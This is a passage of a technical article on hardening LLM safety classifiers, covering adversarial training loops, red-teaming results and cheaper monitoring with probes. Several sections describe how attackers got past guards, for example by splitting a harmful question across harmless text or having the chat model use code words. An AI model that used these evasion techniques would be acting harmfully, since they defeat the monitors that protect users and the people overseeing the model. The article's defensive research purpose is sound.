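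The team trained these additions on 600 examples, half of them attacks, and tested Llama Guard 3 on texts altered by 12 attack methods. Average accuracy rose from 3% to 94% on one test set, from 2% to 92% on another and from 22% to 87% on a third. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 100% to 92% in all three. The original 100% overstates the guard's accuracy, since the team used its outputs to help decide which labels to accept, but losing 8 points on easy cases would still matter in use.

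In an ablation on one test set, accuracy under five attacks was between 58% and 72% with only the first adapter. Adding corrections at every fifth layer raised it to between 94% and 98%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 94% to 92%.

These are large gains for 600 examples, but the training examples came from the same three datasets as the tests and covered the same broad types of attack, so the results don't show how the adapter handles an unfamiliar disguise. The training objective brings the adapted guard's output close to the original guard's output. This helps only if the target is the original guard's verdict on the undisguised text, because copying its verdict on the disguised text would teach the adapter to miss the same attacks.

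*Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs on its own method, describes a training objective that uses the guard's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. Zenity ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on a dataset of attacks, separated the attacks the model caught from those it missed, and trained the model to move the activations of missed attacks towards those of caught ones. The idea is that the guard already represents some attacks correctly and only needs to represent the others the same way.

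Prompt Guard 2 originally caught about 30% of the 208,095 attacks in LLMail-Inject. After the training, it caught 1,826 of 1,841 attacks that it had previously missed, or 99.2%. But on other datasets it gave very high scores to harmless inputs. A likely cause is that the training data contained only attacks, so nothing in the objective kept harmless inputs separate from the caught attacks. The model ranked attacks above harmless inputs better than any other model compared, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, better-calibrated models such as ProtectAI's caught more attacks. Zenity Labs recommends the method where people review the flags, but considers it risky for automatic blocking.

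### Whether adversarial data makes a model worse elsewhere

Researchers raised this objection before guardian models were common. In adversarial data collection, people write examples while watching a model's answers and try to make it fail. Training on these examples may fix those failures but make the model worse on other inputs.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with a randomised experiment. They assigned crowdworkers to write questions about the same Wikipedia passages, either with no model present or with a bonus for each question that a model got wrong. Then they trained several language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on sets of equal size. On three adversarial test sets, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher after training on questions that had fooled a model than after training on ordinary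 ones. On 12 other test sets, models trained on adversarial data usually did worse. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions. The table gives BERT's percentage of exactly correct answers on two of them.

| BERT's training questions | HotpotQA | BioASQ | BioASQ, with the original training data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled the model | 27.2 | 23.5 | 31.7 |
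| A random sample of those written to fool it | 37.5 | 30.3 | 34.9 |
| Ordinary questions | 41.2 | 35.1 | 38.8 |

Mixing in the original data narrowed the gap on BioASQ from 11.6 points to 7.1. In the middle row, questions from people trying to fool the model harmed performance less when the training set also included their failed attempts. By analogy, a developer who collects disguised attacks should keep some that the reference model f catches, as well as those it misses.

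Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They had workers write statements about ten passages, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. For the first four rounds, training on the first group's statements gave the best results. After 20 rounds, training on the third group's statements worked best, and the resulting model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the first group's when tested on new, expert-written statements about the same passages. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as one written without a model.

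This answers only part of the objection. On two test sets with other passages, training on any of the three kinds of data left accuracy about where it started, so the long collection made no visible difference there. Both experiments also used older models on tasks where the answer does not depend on a safety policy.

Later work on guards gives less direct evidence, because the projects did not assign collection methods at random. Zenity Labs trained on attacks alone, and its model gave harmless inputs high scores. Lv and colleagues used an equal mixture and still lost 8 points on unaltered text. SusFactor flagged more harmless prompts at the same threshold when its training data included bug-bounty reports. These results and those of Kaushik and colleagues are a good reason not to train only on attacks that succeed. A mixture reduces the harm but does not reliably remove it.

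### When to mix, reweight or leave the data alone

Before changing anything, the developer should read about 100 of the examples with the highest loss and test the guard separately on plain harmful requests, on new attacks of the missed pattern and on harmless traffic. The choice then depends on what these checks find:

- **Many of the labels are wrong.** Correct them and train again before changing any weights.
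- **The guard still misses plain harmful requests.** Add broad, ordinary data before collecting more hard examples, since ordinary data was the better choice in Wallace and colleagues' early rounds.
- **The labels are sound, but the missed pattern makes up a small part of the loss.** Reweight it if the set has several hundred different requests of that kind. With only a few dozen, write more first. Double the weight in steps, and stop when recall on new attacks no longer improves or false alarms exceed the operator's limit.
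- **Most of the training data is hard.** Mix in easy examples, both harmless traffic and attacks that f already catches. No ratio has good evidence behind it. Liu and colleagues gave their original training loss twice the weight of the preference loss to keep the guard from collapsing. An equal mixture is a reasonable start, with more easy examples if results on ordinary traffic get worse. Sangfor also adjusts the balance according to whether its guard has been missing attacks or over-blocking.
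- **The guard catches new attacks of the pattern, and its remaining errors have nothing in common.** Leave the data as it is.

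## Training the guard against an attacker that keeps adapting

A set of hard examples goes out of date once the guard has trained on it, because the improved guard makes different mistakes. Adversarial training deals with this by repeating the search. An attacking program looks for inputs that the current guard mislabels, the guard trains on them, and the program starts again on the new guard. One round has four steps:

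1. The developer gives the program a batch of prompts with known labels.
2. The program rewrites each prompt and submits it to the guard until the guard gives the wrong label or the program runs out of attempts.
3. A filter removes rewrites that have lost the original meaning.
4. The guard trains on the remaining rewrites, usually mixed with ordinary or earlier examples.

Over many rounds, this approximates the objective

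min_θ E[ max_{r ∈ R} ℓ(g_θ(r(x)), y) ]

R is the set of rewrites that the attacker can produce without changing the request in prompt x. For each prompt, the inner maximization selects the rewrite with the highest loss, and training lowers that loss on average. The attacker can't try every rewrite, so it finds only some of the worst ones. The guard isn't trained on disguises outside R.

The reference model in this scheme is the guard's own latest version, so the distribution Q of its errors changes after every round.

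### Human attackers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran the loop with people as attackers. They started with a classifier of offensive messages, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers earned a point for each offensive message that the classifier labeled safe. They could earn up to five points and had two tries at each one. After every 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the classifier and had the workers attack again. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

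From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the latest one. In the third round, the original classifier let through about 83% of the messages workers tried, and the latest one let through 19%. The same rule would suit a guard that works beside a general-purpose model, since an attack has to get past both.

The team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. On test messages from the attack rounds, a classifier trained on these ordinary messages had an F1 of 41.8, compared with 67.6 for the one trained on attacks. But the attack-trained classifier did worse on Wikipedia comments, where F1 fell from 83.3 to 78.0. It caught more of the offensive comments there (recall rose from 82% to 86%) but also flagged more harmless ones (precision fell from 85% to 71%). The team had added nine harmless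 messages to the training data for every offensive one, but these were small talk between strangers and had little in common with the attacks.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a classifier that almost never fails. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors first wrote texts by hand that the classifier got wrong, then a language model paraphrased those texts, and finally contractors edited texts with a tool that helped them fool the classifier. After the classifier was trained on all three kinds of attack, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

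Performance on ordinary stories barely changed. Every version missed two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations but also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. A story generator can write another continuation when one is rejected, but a guard with that false positive rate would be unusable.

After the training, the failures that contractors found were milder, judging by one researcher's ratings of ten texts per classifier. Members of the research team still found blatant failures when they used the same tool with different tactics. The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting training examples with the tool, so a contractor could reuse a successful tactic for a long time. Part of the measured gain may come from the classifier learning what the tool's output looks like.

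### How DARWIN-Guard trains

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a program as the attacker. The program keeps a pool of rewriting strategies. It collects them from public sources and varies them, and it admits new ones only if they work in tests on a small chat model. When an attempt on a guard fails, the program uses the result to decide which strategy to add next. The pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies.

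The guard starts as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds. It trains on plainly worded harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests. The attacker disguises both kinds, trying to make the guard pass the harmful prompts and flag the harmless ones, so each round produces new paired harmless examples. It gets up to 20 attempts per prompt, and if none succeeds, the last one is used anyway. Another language model then checks that the rewrite still asks for the same thing. Each rewrite keeps the label of its original.

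The loss has one term for disguised prompts and one for the originals:

L(θ) = E[ ℓ(g_θ(x̃), y) ] + λ · E[ ℓ(g_θ(x), y) ]

Here x̃ is the disguised version of x, and λ is 1 in all experiments. Even with equal weights, the version of the prompt that the guard classifies less well contributes more to the total loss. If the guard gives the correct label a probability of 20% on a disguised prompt and 95% on its original, the losses are 1.61 and 0.05, and the disguised prompt accounts for 97% of the total. The shares become more even as the guard improves.

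The second term is meant to preserve the guard's existing abilities, as broad data does in other targeted training. But it covers only prompts from the same two collections. Qwen3Guard can also classify a chat model's answers, and neither DARWIN's training nor its tests include that task.

Each round uses 500 examples:

| | Disguised | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless | 225 | 225 |

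Over 20 rounds, the guard therefore trains on only 500 disguised harmful prompts, compared with 4,500 disguised harmless ones.

### What the loop adds to a fixed dataset

Qi and colleagues trained several versions of the guard with the same number of examples and the same budget, and measured average recall on nine public sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
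| Fixed dataset, written in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

The fixed dataset alone accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. With the same 200 strategies, writing new attacks against each version of the guard adds 2.9 points, and letting the pool of strategies change in response to the guard adds another 2.5. A pool that grows without this feedback does no better than a fixed pool of 200, so the feedback seems to matter more than the growth. Compared with the fixed dataset, the full loop cuts the miss rate from 10.4% to 5.0%.

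The smaller gaps should be given little weight, since the training settings list only one random seed. Much of the improvement over Qwen3Guard comes from one test set, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52% to 90%. Without S-Eval, the average gain would be 6.8 points instead of 10.3. The team also ran Qwen3Guard with instructions that allowed only "safe" and "unsafe" and left out its usual middle label, which may have changed its score.

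### Unfamiliar attacks and harmless prompts

The team kept some attack families out of every stage of training. It used 30 strategies from these families to disguise 100 harmful requests, then tested saved versions of the guard on the disguised requests. The guard saved when the pool had 50 strategies let 54% of the attacks through, and the final guard let through 26%. The version trained without feedback let through 38%, and a version whose attacker kept its original 50 strategies let through 49%.

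Some of what the guard learned thus carries over to new disguises. It still misses about one in four of the attacks that use them, five times its miss rate on the public test sets. A real attacker would probably get more attacks past the guard, because the team wrote these once and did not adapt them to it.

How many harmless prompts the guard lets through depends heavily on disguising both harmful and harmless prompts in training. The table shows the share it let through on PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions, and on JBB-Benign, the harmless part of a jailbreak test.

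| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Recall on harmful prompts rose in both weakened versions. A developer who looked only at recall would have preferred a guard that blocks three quarters of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign. The full method also allowed 97.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, another test of over-blocking. YuFeng-XGuard, the guard with the next-highest average recall, allowed 94.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 59.0% of the requests in JBB-Benign.

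However, these tests don't measure how often the guard flags a harmless prompt in an unfamiliar disguise, because the harmless prompts are all in plain wording and the held-out attacks are all harmful. If the guard flags most such prompts, some of the fall from 54% to 26% is over-blocking.

### Where the gains flatten

The first rounds tend to improve the guard most. The scores of Dinan and colleagues' workers fell by 2.0 points after the first retraining and by about 1.0 after the second. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) followed such a loop for longer. Their guard checks the actions that an AI agent proposes, such as changing a bank transfer, and the attacker can read the guard's refusal messages.

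FORK adapts its guard and attacker, both language models, by changing the written lessons each receives with its instructions between rounds, without training any parameters. Each side had four updates, based on 65 training pairs of a harmful goal and a harmless one in the same setting. The team then ran every version of the attacker against every version of the guard.

| Version of the guard | Attack success rate, averaged over attackers |
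|---|---|
| Initial | 51.0% |
| After one update | 36.5% |
| After two updates | 32.7% |
| After three and four updates | Between 32.7% and 37.5% |

The first update brought 14.5 of the 18.3 points of improvement, and the last two brought none. The team deployed the guard from the second update.

These figures come from the training pairs, so they do not measure performance on new attacks, and each pair accounts for about 1.5 points. Still, if a guard has stopped improving on its training pairs, more rounds on the same pairs are unlikely to make it much better elsewhere.

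The held-out results give another reason to check what the loop contributes, because the guard stopped attacks about as well without its learned lessons. With the models used in training, attackers succeeded in 95.0% of new scenarios with no guard, 31.1% with the finished guard, and 30.3% with the same guard using a fixed refusal message and no learned lessons. The lessons mainly helped the agent complete more of its legitimate work under attack, 68.4% of tasks compared with 58.6%.

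Training a guard's parameters on fresh prompts may keep improving it for longer. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, adversarial data helped only after many rounds, but people wrote new statements for each round, whereas FORK reused its 65 pairs. When results on held-out attacks stop improving, a developer should therefore try new source prompts or a different attacker before running more rounds with the same ones.

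### Cycling between weaknesses

Training a guard against one attacker can also undo its earlier gains against another. Suppose a guard lets through 60% of attacker A's attempts and 20% of attacker B's, and training it against A reverses those rates. Training it against B may then switch them back, and the developer can keep alternating between the two without making progress.

Man and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping all earlier attackers and guards. They record the success rate of attacker i against guard j as M_ij, and choose a mixture of attackers, x, by solving

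max_x min_y xᵀ M y

where y is a mixture of guards. In the example, the solution is to use A and B equally often. This mixture succeeds 40% of the time against either guard, so swapping one weakness for the other no longer looks like an improvement.

When the team trained against only the latest opponent, attackers succeeded in 36.2% of new scenarios, compared with 31.1% for the full method. The team trained each variant only once because of the cost, so some of the gap may be luck. Keeping the old attackers in training did not prevent every relapse. On the training pairs, the attacker's second version succeeded 31.2% of the time against the guard's second update and at least 39.1% against its third, a difference of about five pairs.

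Other projects saw less of this. DARWIN's later guards resisted its earlier attackers better than the earlier guards had. At Redwood, attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, which suggests that most of the remaining failures were old weaknesses rather than new ones created by training. Keeping earlier attacks in the training data, as Dinan and colleagues did, is still an easy precaution.

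### What the search costs

Each improvement to the guard makes the next batch of failures take longer to find. At Redwood's rate of 13 minutes per failure, finding 1,000 failures would take about 217 hours, and at 26 minutes per failure it would take about 433.

A program is cheaper, but the same trend applies. DARWIN-Guard's 5,000 disguised prompts required between 5,000 and 100,000 rewrites, not counting those the filter removed or the work of building the strategy pool. The rewriting model has only 7 billion parameters, and the guard trained on a server with four Nvidia H200 processors, so a well-equipped laboratory could do this.

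On one test set, the finished attacker needed an average of 2.7 queries to get past the original Qwen3Guard, so early training rounds should need few attempts per prompt. Later, more prompts will probably reach the limit of 20 attempts, and the last attempt then enters the training data even though the guard already labels it correctly. The guard learns less from such an example, although it took the most attempts to produce. A developer with little computing power may do better to use a strong attacker to generate one fixed dataset and accept a smaller gain.

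### The attacker's range

In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers trained by reinforcement learning soon repeat themselves. Their system, EvoSafety, gives the attacker an external library of strategies that developers can expand without retraining the attacker. They report that the defence stopped 99.6% of attacks, about 14 points more than Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard also supplied the training reward and judged the test, so a harmful answer it missed would count as a successful defence.

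Other evidence points to the need for outside material. When Qi and colleagues stopped their attacker from collecting new strategies, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78% to 52%, a larger drop than when they removed any of three other components. The complete attacker succeeded 92% to 100% of the time against chat models that two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, had trained in their own attack loops, so learning to resist the attacker in one loop evidently did not prepare these models for an attacker from another.

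The training attacker should also see whatever a real attacker would see, including any explanation users get when the guard blocks a request. When Man and colleagues hid the guard's refusal messages from the attacker during training, later attackers who could read them succeeded in 39.5% of new scenarios, compared with 31.1% when the training attacker had seen the messages. That was no better than the result for a guard that explained its refusals but had no learned lessons, against which attackers succeeded in 39.3%.

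Human attackers also have a limited range, and their task can narrow it further. The average score of Dinan and colleagues' workers had fallen to 1.6 out of 5 when they wrote single messages. It rose to 2.89 when they could reply within a conversation, because a harmless sentence can be offensive as an answer to the one before it. After training on these replies, a classifier that read only the last message had an F1 of 59.0, compared with 66.4 for one that also read the conversation.

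## Misses that more training examples do not fix

Dinan and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same data, one that read only the last message and one that read the whole conversation. More data would not have helped the first recognize a sentence that is offensive only as an answer, because it never received the sentence before it. A developer should therefore find the cause of a miss before collecting more examples. The guard may lack examples of the attack, the context that reveals it, the capacity to tell it from harmless requests, or a clear rule about what counts as harmful.

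### Finding the cause

| What the guard lacks | Sign | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Reviewers agree that the text is harmful, and the training data contains little like it | Train on 100 new examples, then on 200. Recall on fresh attacks keeps rising |
| Context | The text looks harmless until someone reads the rest of the conversation | Show reviewers only what the guard receives. They miss the harm too |
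| Capacity | The guard gets such texts wrong even after training on hundreds of them | Train a larger guard on the same data. It catches them |
| A clear rule | Reviewers who have read everything still disagree | Have two people label 50 cases separately, agree on a written rule and label 50 more. They now agree more often |

Before any of this, the developer should resend the missed request through the live system and check that the guard received all of it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that bugs in their infrastructure could let attacks through, and training does not fix such bugs.

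The tests for context and rules need only readers, so they should come before any training. The guard's errors on its own training data can help separate missing examples from missing capacity. If the guard labels those examples correctly but fails on fresh ones, it has probably memorised them and needs more varied examples. If it fails on the training examples too, and their labels are right, it is probably too small. A cluster of misses can have several causes, so it is better to sort them individually.

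### Missing context: Constitutional Classifiers++

The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained on synthetic data, checked requests and answers separately. Attackers later found ways past both checks. Some scattered pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, and the chat model reassembled them. Others got the chat model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The classifier that checked answers did not receive the request, so the answer looked like a recipe.

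In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then keeps checking the request and answer together as the chat model writes, and can stop the answer partway. The team used their existing request classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the whole exchange without training it for this task.

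Red-teamers then attacked both systems, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. The old system had 13 in 695,000 queries and the new one had 2 in 226,000, or about half as many per query. This difference could be chance, because at the old rate 226,000 queries would produce about four on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The old system also checked answers with a smaller model, so context may not explain the whole difference.

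The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the team built a two-stage cascade similar to OpenAI's, in which only exchanges that look suspicious to a cheap classifier reach a better one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic passed on, the cost is

c₁ + f · c₂

The first stage was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The first stage can flag one exchange in ten because the user notices nothing unless the second stage also flags the exchange.

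With newer models and more efficient serving, the cascade cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. No attack in the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts outside the programme found attacks that did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Since most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, the team replaced it with a linear probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activations at each token and turns it into a probability of harm:

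p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t holds the activations at token t, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the chat model computes the activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the team estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

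Each of the probe's training labels covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The team averaged the weighted sum over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not raise a flag. They also weighted each position's loss by e^z, where z is this average. A position with z = 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with z = −2, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. Each change lowered the attack success rate on about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, and using both lowered it the most. The team used about a quarter of its training set, and adding more examples brought no improvement.

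In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination performs better than either one alone because their scores are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
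|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 40-fold reduction in compute, from 150 to 3.5. Compared with the original pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, on which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. The paper reports this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original system. The gain looks smaller in the table, where the team's own version of the old design refused 0.073% and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

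Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that gets the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. An attack that worked on only seven questions would not have counted. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

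Even a whole exchange can be too little context, because attackers may spread an operation over several requests that each look harmless. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that in November 2026 Anthropic began offering business customers a system that looks for patterns across requests.

### Missing capacity, and cheaper ways to get it

A larger guard can make up for missing capacity, but running it on all the traffic takes more compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a monitor could instead use the capacity of the chat model it protects. They compared linear probes, copies of the chat model with only the last layers retrained, and separate classifiers of five sizes, all from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

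The trained monitors learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised questions, some using disguises that were not in the training data, and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get past an earlier system. The team measured recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

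| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the chat model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | Slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25% |

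(Some of these costs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret.)

The first two probes have the same weights and differ only in how they combine token scores. Suppose 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 have a harm score of 0.9 and the rest have 0.02. The average over the whole text is about 0.04, too low to reveal the harmful passage. A running average of the last few tokens rises to nearly 0.9 inside the passage, and the monitor keeps the highest value.

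Using the monitors that need little compute as the first stage of a cascade cut compute use more than tenfold with little loss of detection. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear benefit. Every monitor was trained on the same prompts, so the differences between them must come from the models, not the data. The retrained-layer monitors had a higher loss on ordinary validation data than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test attacks, so a developer who chose by validation loss alone would have rejected them.

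The red-teamers in this study had been attacking other models and did not know about the probes, so someone attacking the monitors directly might do better. The later red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ partly addresses this limitation. Probes also require access to the chat model's activations, which developers who use the model through an API don't have.

A newer method reuses the chat model's computations without a probe. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, and Claude then outputs a brief safety assessment. This takes little extra compute because the system has already stored those computations. At a false positive rate of 1%, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures do not account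 for harm that both missed. The method marks conversations for review but does not block them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

### Unclear rules and guards that read them

When reviewers disagree about a request, someone has to write a clearer rule. With an ordinary classifier, the developer must then relabel the affected examples and retrain, but a guard that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, needs only the new rule. OpenAI recommends this kind of guard where harms change quickly or developers have too few examples to train a good classifier.

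Following a policy is a skill that improves with training. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% on the internal test, while the chat model it started from scored 32.5%. The report also warns that the guard's written reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy it received, so a developer should not rely on that reasoning to explain a miss.

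These guards do much worse when a policy's rules have exceptions or conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models which rules of a policy were broken in each of 1,000 conversations. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions. It got 42.3% of those harder cases right when it was asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out.

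The benchmark is strict, since a guard can block a conversation correctly without listing every broken rule. Still, the increase from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that developers can reduce these misses by splitting a policy into short questions, putting each exception next to its rule, and combining the answers with ordinary code. This requires many more calls to the guard, about 29 per conversation at that level of the test.

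A guard may also follow its earlier training instead of the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a test for this in image guards, in which the image stays the same but a new policy changes the correct decision. A developer can do the same with text by reversing a rule and checking whether the verdict reverses.

However, a clear rule does not give a guard model knowledge it lacks. In *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional work, gpt-oss-safeguard with a custom policy was much better than Qwen3Guard at spotting unsafe instructions, but larger chat models acting as judges were better still. *SafePro* concludes that existing guards lack the professional knowledge needed for this task.

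Guards that write out their reasoning are also slower, by a factor of more than ten in *LPG* (2026). *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster design that finds the relevant rule in a tree of policies, then classifies the text under it. The design takes 240 milliseconds on average for both steps and has a reported accuracy of 93.7%.

### Persona Guardrail: revising the rules and not the model

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses for its AI assistants. It checks whether a message fits an assistant's purpose, so that a ride-booking assistant does not give medical advice. The guard is an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Uber improves it mainly by editing lists of what each assistant may and may not do.

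The team tested five sets of instructions with the same model on 2,000 messages for four kinds of assistant.

| Instructions to the guard | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed purposes | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
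| List of forbidden purposes only | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

To revise the list, the team read the guard's errors, tightened overly broad entries and clarified where each assistant's job ends. The revision raised detection by ten points without blocking more legitimate messages. Because those errors came from the test messages, Pal and colleagues split the messages into halves and repeated the experiment. The first list caught 81.5% of out-of-scope messages in one half, and the revised list caught 93.6% in the other.

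The method probably works less well than these results suggest. The labels follow the same list of allowed purposes that the guard receives, and the benchmark's two halves resemble each other because many of the attacks came from templates. An allowlist also suits a travel assistant much better than a general chat model, which has no short list of legitimate purposes.

Uber also tried a fine-tuned classifier, which did well on the assistants in its training data but worse on new ones or when an assistant's job changed. Written lists carry a different risk, because an attacker may get hold of them. In the team's tests, the guard blocked over 90% of automated attacks in most settings, but only a little over 85% of those from the strongest attacker when that attacker had the exact list.

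Uber treats a revised list much like a new model. Before the list takes effect, Uber tests it on separate data, has a person review it, and then runs it on live traffic without letting it block anything.

### One request, four causes

Suppose a guard passes the request "Where can I buy Blue Dash?", where Blue Dash is an invented brand name for a newly banned stimulant. Any of the four causes could explain this miss.

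If reviewers who know the brand all call the request harmful, and the training data never mentions the brand, the guard probably lacks examples. The remedy is to train it on questions about buying this and similar products, paired with harmless questions about legal energy drinks. Recall on new requests should rise as the developer adds more of the purchase questions.

But Blue Dash might also be the name of a running shoe. Reviewers who read only the request would call it harmless, but they would disagree with reviewers who had also read the previous message, about staying awake for two days. Training on the request alone would teach the guard to block ordinary requests for the shoe. The developer should include the conversation in the guard's input and test it again before adding any training data.

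The guard may instead be too small. For example, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters may still confuse banned and legal brands after training on several hundred of them with correct labels, while one with 8 billion parameters learns them from the same data. The developer can switch to the larger guard or use it as a second stage, provided that the small one forwards every question about buying such products. Ordinary code that checks for names on a list of banned brands might be cheaper than either.

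Finally, some countries may ban the stimulant while pharmacies in others sell it. If the policy forbids only help with buying "illegal drugs", reviewers will disagree even after reading the whole conversation. The person responsible for the policy has to decide whether the user's country matters. If the guard takes its policy as input, the developer can then edit the rule and check that the verdict changes, whereas an ordinary classifier requires relabeling every affected example and retraining.

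## Testing the trained guard on new attacks and harmless requests

A guard can get every training example right and still fail in use. It may have memorised the attacks, learned to recognise only their disguise, started blocking harmless requests that look similar, or lost its ability to recognise undisguised harmful requests. These problems need separate tests, because an overall score can improve while one of them gets worse.

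### Four tests

| Test | Example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks from trained families | A request for a forged prescription, written as a scene, when the training scenes were about other crimes | The guard memorised its examples and needs more varied ones |
| Held-out families | The same request in a cipher, when the training data had no ciphers | The guard recognises particular disguises, and the next new one will probably get through |
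| Harmless requests that resemble attacks | A scene in which a character resets her own password | Over-blocking: the training data needs more paired harmless examples |
| Earlier general benchmarks | A plain question about making a bomb | Forgetting: the training data needs more broad examples |

The developer should also run these tests on the guard as it was before the training, because the results are hard to judge without a baseline. DARWIN-Guard let through 26% of attacks from held-out families, compared with 54% for an early version. Trained and held-out families can also be hard to separate. For instance, the altered attacks in *Rapid Response* were closely related to the ones in training.

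According to UK AISI in 2026, automated attacks have still defeated strong deployed classifiers, so no fixed test set can certify a guard.

### Keeping variants of one attack together

Suppose a developer disguises each of 100 harmful requests in 10 ways, which gives 1,000 attacks, and picks 200 at random for testing. On average, each test attack will have about seven other versions of the same request in the training data, so the guard can do well by memorizing the requests.

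It is safer to divide the requests and the disguises separately:

| | 8 disguises used in training | 2 held-out disguises |
|---|---|---|
| **80 requests used in training** | 640 attacks for training | 160 attacks left out |
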